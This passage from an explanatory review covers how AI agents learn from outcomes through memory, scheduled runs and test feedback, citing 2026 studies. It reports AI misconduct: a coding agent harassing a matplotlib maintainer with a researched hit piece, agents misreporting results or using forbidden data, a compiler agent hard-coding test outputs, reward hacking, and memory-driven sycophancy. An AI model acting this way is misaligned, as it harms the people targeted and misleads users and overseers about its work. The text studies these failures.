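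### Lessons from success and lessons from failure

Attribution is also difficult when a store holds many lessons. If the April newsletter does well after the model has read five rules, the result doesn't show which of them helped. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, describes this as a credit assignment problem, because an outcome follows a long chain of decisions about what to write, keep, retrieve and use, and improving the memory means finding the decisions that mattered. Ai adds that the scope of feedback is hard to judge. If a user rejects a travel plan, the lesson may apply to that conversation, that user or everyone.

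As Ai points out, software agents have an advantage over people here because researchers can run the same model on the same task again with a different memory. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) used this to compare two kinds of lesson. GPT-5.5 worked through four sequences of 200 different tasks. Each task required it to find suitable tools among hundreds and call them correctly. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed the attempts and updated two lists of up to ten lessons each, one of behaviour worth repeating and one of advice for avoiding or improving what had gone wrong. The reviewing model never saw the correct answers, so it judged success from the record, which included the tools' error messages.

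The experiment then gave the agent one list, both lists or neither:

| Lessons in the context | Needed tools found | Needed calls made correctly | Share of calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
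| Both | 81.1% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Each row covers 720 tasks. Lessons from failures led the agent to find more of the tools it needed, and lessons from successes led it to make fewer wrong calls and finish sooner. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The agent also gave significantly more correct answers with any of the three kinds of memory than with none, but the differences in correct answers among the three could easily be due to chance.

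In one task, a user needed a fact about the number 42, teaching material on diversity and an example sentence for the word "excellent". Without lessons, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary and invented plausible links for the teaching material. With both lists of lessons, it searched for each part separately and found a tool for each.

The five-point gain in correct answers with both lists is less than half the gain from corrections in the banking experiment, but the tasks did not repeat, so the agent couldn't have looked up the answers. Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. When an agent working on one user's tasks received lessons from another user with mostly different interests, and could not update them, its share of correct answers rose from 72% to 75%. Lessons from its own tasks raised it to 78%.

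The failure lessons did no harm here, perhaps because the agent read advice drawn from its failed attempts rather than the attempts themselves, which Kwon and colleagues' models tended to copy. The comparison can't show that the agent learns something different from failures than from successes, because the reviewing model had to word the two kinds of lesson differently. The paper states that it did not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the source.

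### Measuring what a set of lessons contributes

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *UPLIFTMEM*, measure the contribution of particular memories. For a task c and a set of memories S, they define the uplift as

Δ(c, S) = V(c, S) − V(c, ∅),

where V is the average score the agent would get on the task, including a bonus for finishing cheaply, and ∅ means that it reads no memories. To estimate the uplift, they run the agent once with the set and once without it, and subtract.

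In the paper's example, a shopping agent has to find a waterproof backpack for under $60. Without memory, it succeeds by buying one for $49, but with a stored backpack recommendation, it buys one for $89 and fails. An ordinary search ranks the recommendation highly because it is closely related to the task, but its uplift is negative because the agent does worse with it. If the agent had succeeded both with and without a memory, the uplift would be about zero, and the memory would get no credit for a success it hadn't caused.

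Liang and colleagues score whole sets of memories because the value of one memory can depend on the others. Suppose the model writes a good subject line half the time without lessons. One lesson is to name the month's offer, and another gives the location of the shop's list of offers. Either lesson alone might leave the success rate at 50%, an uplift of zero, while both together raise it to 80%. Scoring lessons separately can also overstate their value when two contain the same advice, because each may look valuable alone but the second adds nothing to the first.

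Testing sets of memories takes a lot of computation because every test requires running the agent, and 50 candidate memories with room for at most five give about 2.4 million possible sets. If the harness tests only the sets it already rates highly, it may never correct an estimate that is too low for another set, just as a greedy learner drops subject line B after 40 emails. Liang and colleagues therefore train a small separate model to predict the uplift of untested sets, and use some extra runs to test sets that the harness would not have chosen.

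They choose these runs by how likely the result is to change a decision. Say the estimated uplifts of two sets differ by μ, and the result of an extra run would typically shift this estimate by s. Under their assumption that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the expected benefit of the run is

s · φ(μ/s) − μ · Φ(−μ/s),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. With s = 0.1, the run is worth 0.040 if the sets are level, 0.008 if they are 0.1 apart, and only 0.00004 if they are 0.3 apart. In the last case, the harness already knows which set to use, and another run would almost certainly confirm it.

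To test the method, Liang and colleagues changed only how the harness chose among the stored memories. They used a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether memories of a conversation make a model agree with the user when it shouldn't. On questions about when to rely on memory, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 44.4% to 68.8%. Scoring each memory separately gave 60.0%, and choosing the extra runs at random gave 54.9%. The rate at which the model wrongly deferred to the user fell from 40.0% to 16.5%.

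In the same study, memory often did harm when the harness chose it badly. On a simulated shopping site, Qwen3-8B completed 41.6% of its tasks without memory. It completed fewer with each of the seven rival memory systems that Liang and colleagues tested, and only 31.0% with ReasoningBank. Their own method reached 44.0%, a gain that could be due to chance. Yet ReasoningBank had raised a different model's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on a tool-use benchmark that *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* also used. A lesson memory that helps with one model and kind of task can therefore hurt with another, and the only way to find out is to compare results with those of the same model without memory.

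The shop can't make this comparison exactly, because it can't send the March newsletter twice to the same readers under the same conditions. The owner could have the model write one subject line with its stored rules in the context and another without them, then send each to a random half of her 10,000 addresses. At open rates near 9%, a gap of more than about 1.1 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the two lines could differ in many ways unrelated to the rules, so she would need to repeat the test over several months before crediting the rules with the result.

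## Searching and checking back for later outcomes

A harness can store lessons only from results it receives, and many results appear hours or weeks after the model has finished. A model that can search the web or run again later without a user's prompt may still find some of them.

### What a search has to find

Kulveit and colleagues counted live web search among the minimal ways of closing the loop between a model and the world. Suppose a customer receives the newsletter headed "Spring treats inside!!!" and complains on a public forum that the shop has started sending spam. The model can learn of the complaint through a web search if four things happen:

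1. Someone publishes the model's output or acts on it. Here, the owner sends the newsletter.
2. The effect leaves a trace that the search engine has indexed. The complaint may qualify, but the open rate stays in a private account.
3. The model runs a search that returns the trace. A search for newsletter advice probably won't return the complaint, though a search for the shop's name or the exact subject line might.
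4. The model connects the trace with its own earlier output.

If each step had an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the model would find out about one effect in 16.

Most search results, such as a weather forecast, carry no information about the effects of the model's output. A complaint posted about an email the model wrote does, but such posts are a poor sample of the effects. If the email went to 10,000 people, most of those who ignored or enjoyed it will never post about it, so one complaint is weak evidence about the open rate. Anyone can also plant a false reaction for a model to find.

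### Recognising one's own text

In a new conversation, the context doesn't contain the March subject line unless the harness has stored it. Without a stored copy, the model would have to recognise its own writing in the customer's complaint. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this "amnesic" recognition because the model can't remember writing the text and can rely only on the text's statistical regularities. In its test, a model continues a 128-character opening and later has to tell its own continuation from one a person wrote.

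*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises studies of whether models can recognise their own outputs, which have reached different conclusions. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their outputs from those of people and other models, and that extra training made them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent recognition. The models they tested chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance but others did not.

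Chat training seems to help models recognize their own writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could do this across a range of tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. They also identified a direction in the model's internal activity that they could use to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

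The results in *Know Thyself?* (2025) were much worse. When researchers asked ten models whether they had written a given text, most scored below 90%. A model could score 90% by always answering no if one text in ten were its own. Most models rarely answered yes, so they missed nearly all of their own texts. The models did worse on longer texts, even though longer texts contain more evidence of style. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they did about as well as random guessing.

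A model may still react to its own text without being able to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probabilities on fewer possible next tokens. Chat-trained models had lower entropy after reading text they had written than after reading another model's text, even when all the models wrote as pirates or as scientists. In Llama 3.1 70B, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read the text as its default assistant character. However, to use a complaint about a text as feedback, a model would need to identify the text as its own, and having lower entropy is not the same as identifying it.

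*Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests that a model can recognise its own output by using internal activity from earlier in the same context to check whether the text matches what it had been about to write. The model can't use this check when it finds a complaint in April about a March conversation, because the new context contains no activity from that conversation.

Even fairly good recognition would produce many false matches on the web. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its own texts, misidentifies 10% of other texts as its own, and wrote one in every 1,000 pages it reads. Less than 1% of the pages it identifies as its own would be correct matches (0.0008/0.1007). The same weights also serve many users, so even perfect recognition of the style would show only that some copy of the model wrote the text, not that it came from the shop's March chat.

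A stored record avoids most of this difficulty. If the harness has kept a subject line, the web address of a post or the name of an account, the model can search for that exact text and compare the results with the record, without having to recognise its own style. This may also be safer, since Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own answers tended to prefer them.

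### A coding agent and the reaction to its post

In February 2026, a coding agent published a blog post attacking a software developer and then received the reaction to it. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that work with little supervision. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent looked up his past contributions, wrote the post accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it under the closed proposal on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code.

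The agent planned to check back. Its own account of the dispute, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists "Monitor if Scott responds or doubles down" as the next step. The same post records lessons, including "Fight back" and "Research is weaponizable". The agent wrote these before it knew how anyone would react, so it had little evidence for them except the closed proposal.

The agent's anonymous operator later described how the reaction reached the agent, in a statement that Shambaugh (2026) published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. The operator had told the agent to set up recurring jobs that checked GitHub for mentions of its account. After posting the link, the agent messaged the operator about negative feedback on the proposal. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional".

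The agent then published an apology, also dated 11 February. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent admitted to crossing a line and promised to read project policies before contributing. It added a new lesson, which was to ask for clarification when a decision feels wrong. Shambaugh had replied on GitHub to the attack, explaining that the project considers review burden, trust and community health as well as speed. The apology gave almost the same reasons for the maintainers' rules, so his reply had probably reached the agent's context.

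The agent's other behaviour changed less. Shambaugh reports that it made no more attacks but left the original post online. Willison (2026) wrote in *12th February 2026* that the agent still appeared to be "running riot" across other open-source projects. It kept submitting code and blogging until the account became inactive, after Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut it down.

This loop was closed, because nobody would have criticised the post if the agent hadn't written it. The agent had little trouble connecting the criticism with its action, since people replied on the page where it had posted the link. It only needed to check regularly for mentions of its account name, without searching the web or recognising its own style.

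A web search might have helped it less. Longterm Wiki's summary describes the apology as a programmer's tips for working with matplotlib. A model that searched for the dispute and read only that summary wouldn't connect the apology to the dispute.

The cause of the apology is less clear. The public criticism and the operator's message arrived close together, so either or both may have prompted it. The file that defined the agent's character included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, which suggests that something new in its context outweighed that instruction. In a later comment, the agent wrote that it had not received guidance against wasting tokens on arguing until after the incident. Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on, because the agent also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

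A person may also have been in control throughout. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. His activity log, in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), shows 59 continuous hours of work, with the attack eight hours in. This suggests that software was doing the work, but Willison points out that an operator can easily prompt such an agent while staying in full control. If the operator dictated the attack, they may have dictated the apology too, and then the case would not be evidence of how the model responds to feedback.

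Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* quotes a promise in the apology that the agent would "do better about reading project policies". Outsiders lack the records to check whether that promise reached later contexts. According to its instructions, the agent starts fresh in each session and its files are its memory, so the lesson could have lasted only if a later session read a file containing it.

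### Runs without a user's prompt

The agent's checks for mentions were scheduled runs, in which the harness starts the model at a set time rather than when a user writes. OpenClaw does this every 30 minutes by default, according to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*. The agent reads a checklist from a file, decides whether anything needs doing, and either messages the user or confirms that all is well. A message from a colleague or a signal from other software can also start a run. Consumer assistants have similar features. ChatGPT, for example, can run tasks on a schedule or in response to events in supported apps, according to OpenAI documentation cited in *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

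A scheduled run could bring the newsletter's result back to the model in four steps:

1. When the newsletter goes out, the model saves a note with the subject line, the date and the usual open rate of 9%, and sets a job for three days later.
2. Three days later, the harness starts a new run and puts the note in its context.
3. The model asks the mailing service for the open rate, and the service returns 4%.
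4. The model writes the 4% into the note, beside the subject line.

The schedule only prompts the model to check, and the mailing service must still supply the figure. If the model checks after an hour, many customers won't have read their email, and it might record a failure that would have looked like a success by the weekend. Checking every 30 minutes would solve this, but it would take 336 runs a week to get one figure.

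*ReLiveGym* is a set of eight tasks for testing agents that have to decide when to act over a long period. The tasks cover between two weeks and two months of simulated time. Jin and colleagues replay news, prediction-market prices, Reddit posts and company filings dated after 1 March 2026, later than the known training data of the models they tested. The simulated clock moves forward only when the agent waits, and the agent can see only what was public at that moment. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of waking it:

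- **Sleep.** The model names a length of time and resumes when that time has passed.
- **Watcher.** The model writes a small program that keeps checking for something, such as new headlines about interest rates, and wakes the model when it finds a match.
- **Cron.** The harness wakes the model on a fixed timetable, to which the model can add times of its own.

Whether an agent followed a fixed timetable or chose when to sleep made a large difference on some tasks. One task required the agent to enter company filings into a web form before the stock market next opened. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, entered 83% of the filings correctly and on time with a fixed timetable, but only 23% when it chose when to sleep. Agents that made this choice themselves sometimes skipped whole days. In another task, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent delivered a daily digest for a week, slept for three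 weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.

Waking more often didn't always help. In a task where agents had to keep forecasts of political and economic events up to date, the fixed timetable woke them most often. On that timetable, they kept moving their forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, and many of these confident forecasts turned out to be wrong. On a scale where 0 is the score for always forecasting the average frequency of yes, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 34 with the watcher and −5 with the timetable. The agents may have counted the same news again at each review, or treated their own last forecast as evidence, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

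A well-timed run can catch an event that a regular check would miss. On 6 March, in a task about predicting sudden price moves, one run of GPT-5.6 Terra scheduled itself to wake for the release of the US employment figures. It woke at 13:40 and predicted that the price of a bet on interest rates would fall. The price began to fall a minute later. Few of the repeated runs planned ahead like this, and none of those on the fixed timetable did.

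### Learning from what happened next

In two of the eight tasks, it becomes clear within hours whether the agent was right. In one, the agent predicts which Reddit posts will become popular. It watches ten forums about AI for 30 days and may recommend up to ten posts in any 24 hours. A post counts as popular if it gets at least 50 comments in its first day, which only about 3–4% of posts do. The agent earns full credit for recommending such a post at once and none after six hours. Jin and colleagues report the score, F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. It combines the share of the available credit that the agent earned with the share of its recommendations that were right.

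They tested two ways of using the outcomes. In the first, daily outcome memory, a separate process writes an entry after each simulated day and adds it to the agent's context. The entry lists what the agent predicted, what happened, and figures such as the number of false alarms, so the agent can read each prediction beside its outcome without searching for either. The second method starts three agents at once and each day accepts recommendations only from the one with the best record so far. To save money, the harness drops weaker agents on the second and seventh days.

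| Popularity prediction: F1, ± standard deviation between runs | No learning | Daily outcome memory | Best of three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, sleep | 43.3 ± 11.3 | 37.0 ± 12.9 | 49.2 ± 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, watcher | 38.2 ± 15.6 | 51.1 ± 18.9 | 45.2 ± 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, cron | 41.9 ± 5.3 | 52.1 ± 18.0 | 42.6 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3.7-plus, sleep | 23.9 ± 13.4 | 37.9 ± 13.1 | 32.1 ± 5.4 |
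| Qwen3.7-plus, watcher | 26.3 ± 21.1 | 28.0 ± 17.3 | 37.7 ± 15.2 |
| Qwen3.7-plus, cron | 38.7 ± 18.5 | 55.2 ± 7.9 | 45.7 ± 6.7 |

Memory raised the score in five of the six settings and lowered it in one. If memory had no effect, scores would still rise in at least five of the six settings about 11% of the time. Using the best of three agents raised the score in all six, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Using the best of three was more consistent, but memory had the larger average gain, 8.2 points compared with 6.7.

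Each figure comes from only three to six runs, which varied widely. The largest gain from memory, from 38.7 to 55.2, has a standard error of about 12 points if each condition had three runs, or about 8 if each had six. The table is therefore moderate evidence that memory helps on this task, but weak evidence about any single setting.

Jin and colleagues think memory alone may not be enough to redirect an agent that starts with a poor strategy. Agents that set their own sleep interval usually picked one at the start and kept it. One Qwen run woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. The longer interval explains only part of the gap. If posts arrive evenly and the agent recommends them as soon as it wakes, the average credit still available is 50% with a six-hour interval and 25% with a 12-hour one. Halving the credit can at most halve the score, so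 the 12-hour run must also have chosen its posts badly or acted on too few of them.

Using the best of three agents corrects a bad start without requiring any agent to learn from its mistakes. The harness uses the outcomes to choose among the agents and drops the one with the poor schedule. Monea and colleagues' harness similarly used verdicts to select which guesses the model would see. Using the best of three cost about 1.6 times as much on average, and it can help only if at least one of the agents starts well.

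In the other task with quick outcomes, the agent writes news alerts. It follows eight prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects how likely they think each event is. The agent must name a market that will move sharply within 24 hours, give the direction, and cite a news article as evidence. Scores without learning ranged from 10.6 to 15.5. Memory raised scores in three settings, lowered them in two and left one unchanged, with no change larger than three points. Using the best of three agents raised scores in three settings and lowered them in the other three.

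Some of these comparisons are biased against learning, because the extra text and agents used up the budget. Qwen's watcher runs with memory covered only about a quarter of the four weeks on average before the money ran out.

Jin and colleagues also let a coding agent rewrite the news agent's code every three days, after reading its past alerts and their outcomes. When the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting, the score rose from 11.2 to 13.3, but the three runs varied so much that the gain may be due to chance. Sol worked out whether each miss came from waking at the wrong time, predicting the wrong direction or filtering alerts too strictly, and adjusted the settings to match. When GPT-5.6 Luna did the rewriting, the score fell to 7.3 because Luna added rules that fitted the past few days but failed on the next three. For example, it required a headline to contain one of 45 words, and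 added 47 exceptions that copied the headlines of price moves it had already seen.

*ReLiveGym* left out the more expensive models from the same families, so better models might make better use of the same outcomes. Sol's rewriting suggests this, although it cost so much that it used up the budget early.

### A forecast compared with an action

*ReLiveGym* replays a world that the agent's outputs don't affect. Recommending a Reddit post doesn't add comments to it, and issuing an alert doesn't change prices. In the loop's notation, the next state of the world w′ depends on w and u but not on the output y. The agent's memory entry does depend on y, since it lists the agent's predictions, but the events it records would have happened anyway. The two tasks therefore test how agents learn from hindsight feedback on their judgement, not how they learn from effects they caused.

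| | Hindsight on a prediction | Effect of an action |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The model predicts that a post will get 50 comments | The model writes a subject line, and the owner sends it |
| A different output from the model | The post gets the same comments | The open rate may change |
| The options it didn't choose | The model can look up how the other posts did | Nobody finds out how another line would have done |
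| What a good result shows | The prediction was right | The line may have helped, or something else did |

Learning from predictions is easier in two respects. An agent that recommends ten posts can also check the hundreds it passed over, so it doesn't face the shop's trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Its forecasts also don't change the outcome, so the agent doesn't have to work out what would have happened without them, though it may still misunderstand why a forecast was right.

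Two related benchmarks share this limit. *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events from after a model's training data ends, while agents keep revising the probabilities they assign to possible outcomes. It covers 90 days of news, moves forward a day at a time and lets agents learn from settled questions, according to Jin and colleagues, who adapted one of their tasks from it. *FutureSim* found that leading agents used this opportunity poorly in several ways, but describes their scores as a lower bound, since a better harness or tools could raise them.

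*Live-Evo* (2026) gives clearer evidence that stored experience improves forecasts. Its agent answered 500 questions over ten weeks, and the study compared it with the same agent without stored experience. The study used the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The weekly scores averaged 0.15 with experience and 0.19 without.

The agent with experience did slightly worse in the first week, when it had little to draw on. It did better in eight of the other nine weeks and equally well in one. This fits with learning, as in the banking experiment, where the gains appeared only after the first round. But the advantage peaked at 0.10 in the fifth week and had almost disappeared by the last two, when both versions scored well. The questions in those weeks may have been easier.

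These forecasts almost certainly had no influence on the events, but a real recommendation can influence its own outcome. Suppose a website puts a model's ten picks on its front page, and this alone raises a post's chance of reaching 50 comments from 4% to 20%. Even if the model picked at random, 20% of its picks would become popular, compared with 4% of the rest. In a daily outcome memory, this would look like skill at spotting popular posts. If the website left a random half of the picks off its front page, only 4% of those posts would become popular, which would show that the placement caused the success.

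## When the returned signal is misleading

A model can draw the wrong lesson from feedback even when the feedback appears in the right context, next to the output it concerns, as with the front-page picks. In plain chat, that lesson disappears when the conversation ends, but a harness with memory can bring it back in every later conversation.

### Approval from users

User approval is the easiest feedback for a chat model to get. It usually arrives before anyone knows whether the output worked, so it shows only what the user thought of the output.

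*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far approval and success can diverge in financial work. In each task, a language model plays an investor who has a trading strategy in mind and reveals the details only when the agent asks. The agent has to find market data on the web, using nothing from after a cutoff date, and calculate how the strategy would have performed. A session counts as accepted only if the investor is satisfied and the work passes 15 essential checks. In some of these, a program recalculates the returns from the agent's list of trades or looks for data from after the cutoff.

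Four coding agents and one model without tools made 150 attempts to build a trading strategy for an investor. The investor was satisfied with 35 of them, but none of the 35 passed every check, and some failed in more than one way. In 29, the agent left out the trades or prices needed to confirm its returns. In 15, it used data from after the cutoff or traded before the signal to do so, and in 15, it delivered a strategy the investor hadn't asked for. One satisfied investor had wanted to buy stocks that had recently fallen, but the agent's strategy favoured recent winners. The agent also reported that the largest fall in the portfolio's value was 18.96%, when its own data showed 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

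The investor could still tell plausible reports from poor ones, but not whether a plausible report was correct. The sessions that satisfied the investor had an average quality score of 50.8 out of 100, compared with 21.0 for the agents' other sessions. Two of the essential checks were so strict that nearly every session failed them, but even without those two, only two of the 35 would have passed.

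Cao and colleagues then gave one of the agents, Claude Code, a memory that lasted between sessions. After each attempt, a review step read the evaluator's report and edited the memory. The agent practised each of ten tasks until an attempt was accepted. It failed all ten on the first attempt but eventually passed them all, taking a median of 34.5 sessions per task (range 12 to 132). On the median task, the average number of failed checks fell from 6.3 in the first five sessions to 2.6 in the last five before acceptance.

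Eventual acceptance is weak evidence of learning, because an agent with a constant 2% chance of passing on each attempt would have about a 50% chance of being accepted at least once in 34 attempts. The experiment had no comparison agent that practised for as long without memory. The number of failed checks is better evidence, since an agent that learned nothing should fail about as many at the end as at the start. That number fell on seven of the ten tasks, rose on two and stayed the same on one. Practice stopped at the first acceptance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could repeat its success.

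The investor was satisfied in a median of 34% of the practice sessions before acceptance. Across the ten tasks, the published percentages imply that the investor approved work that failed the checks in about 145 sessions and work that passed them in ten. If the memory had recorded every approval as a success, about 14 in 15 of its recorded successes would have been false. The memory avoided this because it learned from the evaluator's report, which most users of a chat model can't supply.

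### Memory and flattery

A model with memory can also repeat a user's opinions back to them in later conversations. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Together with other changes, these ratings probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. User approval also misled OpenAI before the launch. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

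The ratings changed the model's weights, so their effect came through training rather than memory. OpenAI was more cautious about memory, saying it had seen cases where memory made flattery worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested memory's effect on sycophancy in a controlled experiment. They wrote artificial conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model a multiple-choice question to which that belief suggests a wrong answer. The model was given either the whole conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had taken from it. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions for which the model gave the correct answer without context but switched to the user's wrong answer with it.

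| What GPT-5.2 could read | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

When the model had the whole conversation, it rarely adopted the user's mistake, so remembering the user's opinion was not enough to cause the problem. Most of the increase came from omissions in the memory system's notes, which may record the user's belief as a short statement and drop the assistant's objection. When the simulated assistant challenged the belief instead of supporting it, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which keeps some of the assistant's side of the conversation. The rate hardly changed with Mem0 (43.7% to 42.1%). But when the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, presumably because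 the admission came from the user and the notes kept it.

Models also apparently defer more to old text when the harness presents it as a memory. With the full conversation in the context, the rate on moral questions rose from 12.6% with a minimal prompt to 21.4% with the prompt normally used for memories. This deference helps when the stored belief is correct, in which case 72% to 87% of the models' wrong moral answers became right.

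Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. A warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions cut its rate on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Basing the notes on the assistant's messages as well cut it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides cut it to 12.8%. The last two changes also slightly improved recall on a separate test of long conversations, while the warning slightly reduced it.

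The results don't contradict OpenAI's caution. The sycophancy rates come from conversations written to contain a false belief relevant to the later question, so they measure how often memory does harm in that situation, not how often the situation arises. The memory systems were products for developers, not the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a related failure in which models defer to a user's clearly incorrect opinion because a stored note says the user is an expert. Liang and colleagues reduced wrongful agreement by choosing more carefully which memories the model read, which suggests that the harm depends on the design of the memory.

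### A faulty measure

A program can also return false feedback. If a test expects the wrong answer, a model can pass it only by making its code worse. This is a form of in-context reward hacking, since the score rises while the real aim suffers. The damage can grow over several rounds because each attempt starts from the last one. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could discover ways to game a task just by reflecting on earlier attempts in their context.

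Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied the problem with deliberately wrong tests. They took 184 programming problems, each with a few visible tests and a larger set of hidden ones, and swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests. After each attempt, the harness showed the model one visible test that its program had failed. A correct program fails only the two false tests, so the harness always answered it with false feedback. The hidden tests remained correct and measured the damage:

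| Model | First program | After one round of feedback | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

In one example, a model had to write a program that recognises prime numbers. A false test had already led it to treat 2 as not prime, and another listed 0 as prime. The model added a special case for 0 and wrote in a comment that it had made the change because of the feedback.

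GPT-5 often abandoned a correct program after seeing an incorrect test, then restored it when the next message showed a correct test that the new version failed, so its score rose and fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often kept its mistakes and added new ones. When the tests were correct, however, its score rose over the same number of rounds.

For most models, the most common error was writing a program that solved a different problem, one for which the incorrect test would have been right. The models apparently reinterpreted the task to fit the test. This is harder to notice than an obvious trick such as storing the expected answer, because the new program looks like an honest attempt.

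COBALT is a method for training models to revise code after feedback. Ordinary COBALT training improved the models' programming but also raised the number of hacks counted, from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B. Part of this increase may come from the counting method, because a program counted as a hack only if it passed all the true visible tests, and models that are better at programming pass them more often. When the researchers added examples with false tests to the training, the counts fell to 85 and 119.

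That training made Qwen3 8B robust to the false tests. Its score rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight rounds, whereas with ordinary COBALT training it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. R1-Distill 8B improved at first but ended slightly below where it started. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model trained to doubt feedback may also reject some correct feedback. On a separate set of ordinary problems, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 38.0% to 37.4% with the extra training, but R1-Distill's rose from 31.2% to 32.3%, so the evidence for this drawback is weak. The false tests in training were of the same kind as those in the evaluation, so it is unclear whether the models would resist other kinds of error.

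Correct tests can also mislead if they cover too little. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. All the agents did well on the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. A typical database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each type of command in a separate part and the parts didn't share information.

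Outright cheating was rare, but one case shows how selecting programs by their visible test scores can discard the better one. An agent was building a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It first wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table. The new version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the harness kept it because its visible score was higher.

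The same team's *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* followed agents through 100 rounds of revising code to raise a visible score. In one set of tasks, the agents sped up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of the program alone, and the held-out score measured the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. In the other set, the agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling, and the held-out score used many more test cases than the visible one. In 73.8% of attempts at the first set and 46.8% at the second, the agents improved the visible score without improving the held-out one.

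On the graphics tasks, the gap between the visible and held-out success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100. The agents seem to have found most of the real improvements early. The paper classifies the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may be honest work that made no difference overall. If a small program takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%. An agent that learns from the visible score would still treat the change as a success.

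The study also tested self-criticism, in which the agent reviews its history for signs that it is exploiting the score. When a review followed each new best score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm tasks. Reviews after a random 15% of rounds helped on the graphics tasks, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason why only the middle rate would work, so chance may explain part of the benefit.

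Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. For one database, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 points to 9, because the agent could now see the failures it needed to fix. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

### Credit for the wrong cause

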